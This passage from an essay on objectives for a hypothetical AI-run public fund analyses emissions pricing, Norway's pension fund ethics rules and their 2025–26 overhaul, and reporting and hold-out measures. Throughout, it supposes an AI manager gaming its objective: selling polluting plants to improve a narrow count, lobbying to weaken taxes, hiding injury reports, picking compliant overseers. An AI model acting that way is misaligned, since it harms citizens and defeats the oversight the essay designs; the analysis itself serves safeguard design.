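Outcomes are harder to fake than policies. An article published by the PRI argues that raters who focused on outcomes could motivate companies to show lower emissions and fewer injuries rather than new policies. It also warns that raters disagree about how to interpret outcomes and that analysts need clear benchmarks. A price per tonne of emissions avoids some of this disagreement, because the manager only has to know whether emissions went up or down.

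The biggest weakness of this design is the choice of whose emissions count. Suppose the fund sells a plant to an outside owner at a fair price, and the plant keeps emitting 10 million tonnes a year. The objective improves by $2 billion a year if it counts only emissions from companies the fund owns, but doesn't change if it counts the whole economy's emissions.

The manager could still get around the wider count by closing the plant and importing the same goods from a foreign one that emits 12 million tonnes. Leaving aside any change in profit, the objective changes as follows:

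| Emissions that count | Plant gets a new owner | Plant closes and imports replace it |
|---|---|---|
| The fund's own companies | +$2.0 billion | +$2.0 billion |
| The whole economy | 0 | +$2.0 billion |
| The whole economy and its imports | 0 | −$0.4 billion |
| Actual change in world emissions | None | 2 million tonnes more |

The transfer is plausible, since Duchin and colleagues found that American companies have sold polluting plants that went on polluting. Assuming that an AI manager would do the same to gain $2 billion is a small extrapolation, because a system that literally maximised the narrow count would make any transfer that raised it.

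Charging the manager for emissions it doesn't control would be a real problem for an executive with a bonus, but it matters less for a maximiser. If other companies emit 300 million tonnes whatever the fund does, every plan loses the same $60 billion, so the best plan doesn't change. However, the wider count gives the manager a reason to interfere outside the fund, for instance by buying a rival to close it. Counting imports also means relying on estimates of foreign suppliers' emissions.

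### Return only, with the harm left to taxes and law

The argument for leaving social terms out altogether, often called a separation argument, is that the fund should earn money and leave the legislature to deal with harm.

Suppose a factory could earn an extra $50 million a year with a process that emits 400,000 more tonnes of carbon. If each tonne does $200 of harm, the process costs society $80 million and isn't worth having. A carbon tax of $200 a tonne takes $80 million from the factory's profit, so a manager that considers only return rejects the process too. In general:

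profit after tax = profit before tax − tax rate × tonnes

A carbon tax equal to the harm per tonne has the same effect as pricing carbon in the fund's objective. But the tax also applies to companies the fund doesn't own, so the fund gains nothing by transferring a plant to an outsider. Citizens can change the tax by voting, and they can judge a manager more easily when it has one goal instead of several. Norway gives its state pension funds a financial goal of this kind, the highest possible return at acceptable risk, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026).

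Owning a large part of the economy helps because some of the harm companies do to each other then lowers R without any tax. If a factory saves $10 million by dumping waste in a river, and this costs a fishery $15 million, a fund that owns both loses $5 million overall, so its manager stops the dumping. But R doesn't include harm to people. If the dumping costs swimmers $15 million instead, the fund gains $10 million and the manager lets the dumping continue.

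The separation argument assumes that the legislature sets the tax and the fund takes it as given, which is reasonable for a small investor. Suppose a country's companies emit 100 million tonnes a year and pay $200 a tonne, or $20 billion. Halving the tax would be worth $10 million a year to an investor that owns a thousandth of those companies, and $8 billion a year to a fund that owns 80% of them. If the larger fund's manager maximises return, it would have reason to spend almost that much on changing the law.

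The tax would cancel out if one tried to fix this by crediting the fund with the revenue, on the grounds that the citizens own both the fund and the treasury. A company would lose $200 for each tonne, the fund would get $200 back, and the manager would have no reason to cut emissions. The tax works only if it lowers R, but then the manager gains by weakening it.

A ban on lobbying would help, but someone would have to decide whether it covers donations to think tanks, jobs for former ministers or a warning that a steelworks might close. Legislators also need facts from companies to write good laws, and a fund that owned most companies would employ most of the people who know those facts.

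Prices pose a similar problem. A fund that owned every bakery could raise its return by charging more for bread, and its own citizens would pay the higher price. Competition law normally prevents this by keeping rival owners separate, which is impossible when there is only one owner.

These objections rest on simple arithmetic rather than observed cases, because no investor has ever owned most of an economy. They get stronger as the fund grows, so a return-only objective suits a small fund under good laws much better than it suits the AI fund.

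### Exclusions decided by an outside body

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global is the closest real example of a large public fund with ethical rules. It invests the country's oil and gas income abroad and is worth about $2.3 trillion. Because Norway can't tax or regulate a mine in another country, the fund can't leave ethics to Norwegian law as easily as a domestic fund could.

According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025), Norway's sovereign wealth fund has two equally important aims: to generate returns for current and future generations, and to avoid companies that cause or contribute to serious violations of ethical norms. The second aim works as a limit rather than a weighted term, so a tobacco company can't offset its cigarettes with an excellent safety record.

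Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, manages the Government Pension Fund Global. Until November 2025, a separate Council on Ethics investigated companies and recommended which ones to exclude or keep under observation. Norges Bank's board made the decisions and usually followed the advice. Some of the criteria concern products, such as tobacco, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. Others concern conduct, such as an unacceptable risk that a company contributes to severe environmental damage or serious human rights violations.

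*The Council's activities, 2015–2025* reports that the Council on Ethics assessed more than 1,000 cases in that period. On the Council's recommendation, Norges Bank excluded 88 companies and put 23 under observation. The bank later readmitted 20 excluded companies. By the end of 2025, it had also excluded 65 companies over coal without the Council's involvement.

The Council did much of what ESG raters don't. It found that companies don't necessarily carry out their own strategies, so it asked for whistleblowing reports, action plans and evidence of what had changed. It hired consultants to investigate factories and plantations, often several in the same industry or country so that it could compare them. It also looked into companies that were unwilling to cooperate. But investigators sometimes couldn't visit the places with the worst conditions because they were too dangerous, and the commercial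 screening services the Council used may not have covered every company in the portfolio.

Companies can sometimes get around a clear exclusion rule. From 2016 Norges Bank could exclude miners and power companies that based more than 30% of their business on thermal coal. A hypothetical miner with $3 billion in revenue from coal and $6 billion from other minerals gets 33% of its revenue from coal. If it buys a copper business with $3 billion in revenue, coal's share falls to 25% and the miner is under the limit, though it mines as much coal as before. In 2019 Norway added absolute limits, which now stand at 20 million tonnes mined a year or 10,000 megawatts of coal power capacity. These apply to big diversified companies too, including those that were below 30% without trying to be.

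None of this shows that exclusion makes companies behave better. A company may improve to get back in, or it may sell the offending business, and the Council's figure of 20 readmissions doesn't separate the two.

### What Norway changed in 2025 and 2026

In the summer of 2025, the fund followed the Council's advice and sold its shares in several Israeli companies and in Caterpillar, an American machinery maker whose bulldozers had been used in Gaza and the West Bank. The Trump administration protested about the Caterpillar sale. On 4 November Norway's parliament voted for a review of the ethical rules and a suspension of new exclusions, and interim guidelines took effect three days later. MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny* reports that the government denied being worried about upsetting the United States, where the fund has more than half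 of its assets.

The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026) keep the old criteria but use them only to identify companies that Norges Bank might try to influence. The Council on Ethics passes its findings to the bank and doesn't publish them. By mid-October 2026, the fund had made no ethical divestments under these rules.

A committee led by Svein Gjedrem, a former head of Norges Bank, delivered its proposals on 15 October 2026, as the Norwegian government's *Utvalg som skal vurdere det etiske rammeverket for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2026) records. One of its members teaches at NHH, the Norwegian School of Economics, and NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) summarises the main points:

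- The Council would still assess companies independently, but would no longer recommend what to do about them.
- Norges Bank would choose, and would normally try to change a company's conduct before excluding it.
- The fund could invest in nuclear weapons producers from allied countries that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as nuclear-weapon states.
- The public would still learn which companies the fund excludes and why.

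Tveitdal (2026) reports in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* that the committee would keep most of the climate criteria but let financial concerns outweigh ethical ones. ABC Color's *El líder del Consejo Ético que controla al fondo petrolero noruego amenaza* (2026) reports that the Council's chair, Brandtzæg, said he would resign if the government adopts the proposals, because the Council would become an advisory group "without any power". The government plans to publish its own proposals in spring 2027.

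The committee has a reasonable argument for trying influence first. Excluding a company by selling its shares may have little effect on it, whereas an owner can vote for a new kiln. But the proposal would also have the body that earns the return decide how much of it to give up for ethics. Human central bankers may handle that conflict well, but an AI manager that maximises R would always favour R.

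### Could an AI fund copy the Norwegian model?

The outside body would stay independent only as long as politicians allowed it. Norway's Council had worked for about two decades when parliament suspended its main power, in a process that began with a single disputed sale. The government's reliance on the fund's money probably raised the stakes. The Norwegian government's *Executive summary* estimates that transfers from the fund pay for about 27% of the central government budget in 2026. An AI fund that paid for most of a budget would be even harder to restrain.

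Norges Bank also nominates the Council's five members, though the Ministry of Finance appoints them and sets their pay. This may have worked well in Norway, but an AI manager that chose its own overseers could favour people who rarely object.

The largest difference is that a fund that owned most of the economy would find few buyers for the companies it excluded. When Norway's fund sells its shares in a company, other investors buy them. For the larger fund, excluding a company would amount to closing it or ordering it to stop what it was doing. Norway's finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, already worries that individual decisions matter more than they used to, because ten companies make up over 20% of the fund's share portfolio. An ethics council for a fund that owned most of the economy would be setting industrial policy. It could still ban cluster munitions or forced labour, but it would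 be poorly suited to production decisions such as how much steel to make.

### Measures that the fund reports but doesn't maximise

A legislature could have auditors publish injuries, emissions and workers' opinions every year, and give the manager no credit for any of them. The manager would then have little reason to fake the figures and no reason to improve them. Reporting works only if the figures reach somebody who can act, such as trustees who can block a plan or replace the manager. Chinese officials, for example, took more action against local firms once pollution monitors gave them better data.

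But a measure starts to become a target when people act on it. Suppose trustees block expansion at any company with more than 2 injuries per hundred workers. Blocked plans cost money, so even a manager that considers only return has a reason to keep the figure from going above 2, and discouraging workers from reporting accidents may be the cheapest way. Trustees could reduce this by looking at several kinds of evidence and avoiding fixed triggers, though their decisions would then be less predictable.

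Publishing can also become politically awkward. The Norwegian Council used to publish its full reasoning after the fund sold its shares in a company, which gave other investors and the public information they couldn't get elsewhere. MyJoyOnline reports that Stoltenberg said this openness posed dilemmas, and the interim rules stopped the Council from publishing new findings against companies. The AI fund's duty to report would need legal protection, because its most useful reports would often be embarrassing.

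### Four supporting rules

Keeping social and environmental terms separate would prevent the manager from trading one against another. If a single total counts a death as $10 million and a tonne of carbon as $200, the manager can improve the total by accepting one more death whenever that avoids more than 50,000 tonnes of emissions. Separate limits on deaths and emissions rule this out. Norway's exclusion criteria are an example of separate limits, and ESG ratings show how much detail can be lost in a single total.

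Separate limits make the fund less flexible. Avoiding the last tonne of emissions needed to meet a limit might cost $2,000, even when spending that money on road safety would save more lives. Limits also give the manager no reason to do better than they require. The legislature must still decide what happens when two aims conflict. Norway left that question open by calling its two aims equally important, and the committee's proposal to let financial concerns outweigh ethical ones is a late attempt to answer it.

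The data should also come from bodies that the fund neither pays nor owns. The audit experiment in Gujarat supports this for pollution, though the researchers changed several things at once. Applying the result to a whole economy is an extrapolation, since few independent auditors might be left and a public agency would have to employ them. Taxpayers would pay for that agency, and companies would face more inspections. The agency's budget could also be a weak point, since a government that relies on the fund's profits may not want to pay for unfavorable findings. Setting the budget for ten years at a time would reduce this risk but not remove it.

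A fund's trustees could keep some social measures out of the objective and use these hold-out measures to help check whether a rise in the score was real. Engineers who train AI systems similarly keep some test questions out of the training data to see whether a system has learned the subject or just the questions. Zou's satellite data worked as a hold-out measure because local governments managed their official monitors and probably ignored the satellite.

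Suppose that before the fund starts, companies with one more point of S have 3 fewer hospital visits per thousand workers each year. If the manager then raises S by 2 points, visits should fall by about 6 per thousand. A fall of only 1 suggests that much of the rise in S was cosmetic. Safer companies may have had higher scores for reasons that the manager's changes didn't affect, so the shortfall isn't proof, but the trustees can use it to decide where to send an inspector.

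A hold-out measure also has drawbacks. The fund gives up a useful incentive, and keeping a measure secret is hard to reconcile with public ownership. The measure also becomes less reliable with use, because once trustees punish the manager over hospital visits, the manager will start to target that figure. One compromise, which nobody has tried on a fund, is to publish a list of thirty measures and draw five by lot after the year has ended. Everybody would know what might count, but the manager couldn't concentrate on the five that did.

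Finally, the legislature should revise the terms on a fixed schedule. The Council on Ethics writes that unforeseen situations will always arise, however the guidelines are worded. Norway had to add absolute coal limits three years after the percentage rule, and later had to decide whether a submarine that can carry nuclear missiles counts as part of a nuclear weapon.

Revising the objective makes long-term planning harder. A steelworks that runs for 30 years would go through seven revisions on a four-year schedule. Lobbyists would know when to press for changes, and the manager might bring polluting activity forward to avoid a price rise. A schedule would make it harder to rewrite the rules within months of a disputed sale, as Norway did, but it could also leave a known loophole open for years. Letting an independent agency correct measurement errors at any time, while changes to the aims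 wait for the next review, would limit both hasty rewrites and long-lasting loopholes.

### Is a flawed social term better than none?

Leaving out the social term puts a price of zero on every harm that the law fails to cover. If the true cost of a tonne of some pollutant is between $50 and $300, a charge of $50 is almost certainly too low, but it is closer to the true cost than zero. A noisy score can also help, as even the governance scores did in the simple model of rating errors.

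This case is strongest for a small weight. In the model of real and cosmetic effort, the benefit grows in proportion to the reward, while the cost grows with the square of the reward. With the same costs as before, a reward of 0.1 produces real improvements worth 0.025 and costs companies about 0.006, so the citizens gain overall, whereas at a reward of 1 they lose.

This argument would be weaker if an AI manager owned the companies, because it would make cosmetic changes cheaper. As an illustration, if their cost fell to a tenth, any reward above about 0.05 would do more harm than good, compared with 0.4 before. A reward small enough to be safe would then achieve very little.

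Even a tiny reward can do harm if the fund earns it by sacrificing something more valuable that nobody measures, as with the warehouse cameras. A flawed term can also give a legislature an excuse to stop worrying about whatever the term leaves out. But the legislature can correct a flawed term at the next review, whereas if it starts with return alone, it must first win the argument that anything else should count.

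Whether a flawed term is worth including therefore depends on the flaw. A carbon price that is too low still pushes the manager in the right direction, as long as it covers the whole economy and its imports, and someone outside the fund counts the emissions. A rating that gives points for policies mostly pushes the manager to write more policies, so the fund might do better with no such term and a good set of published figures.
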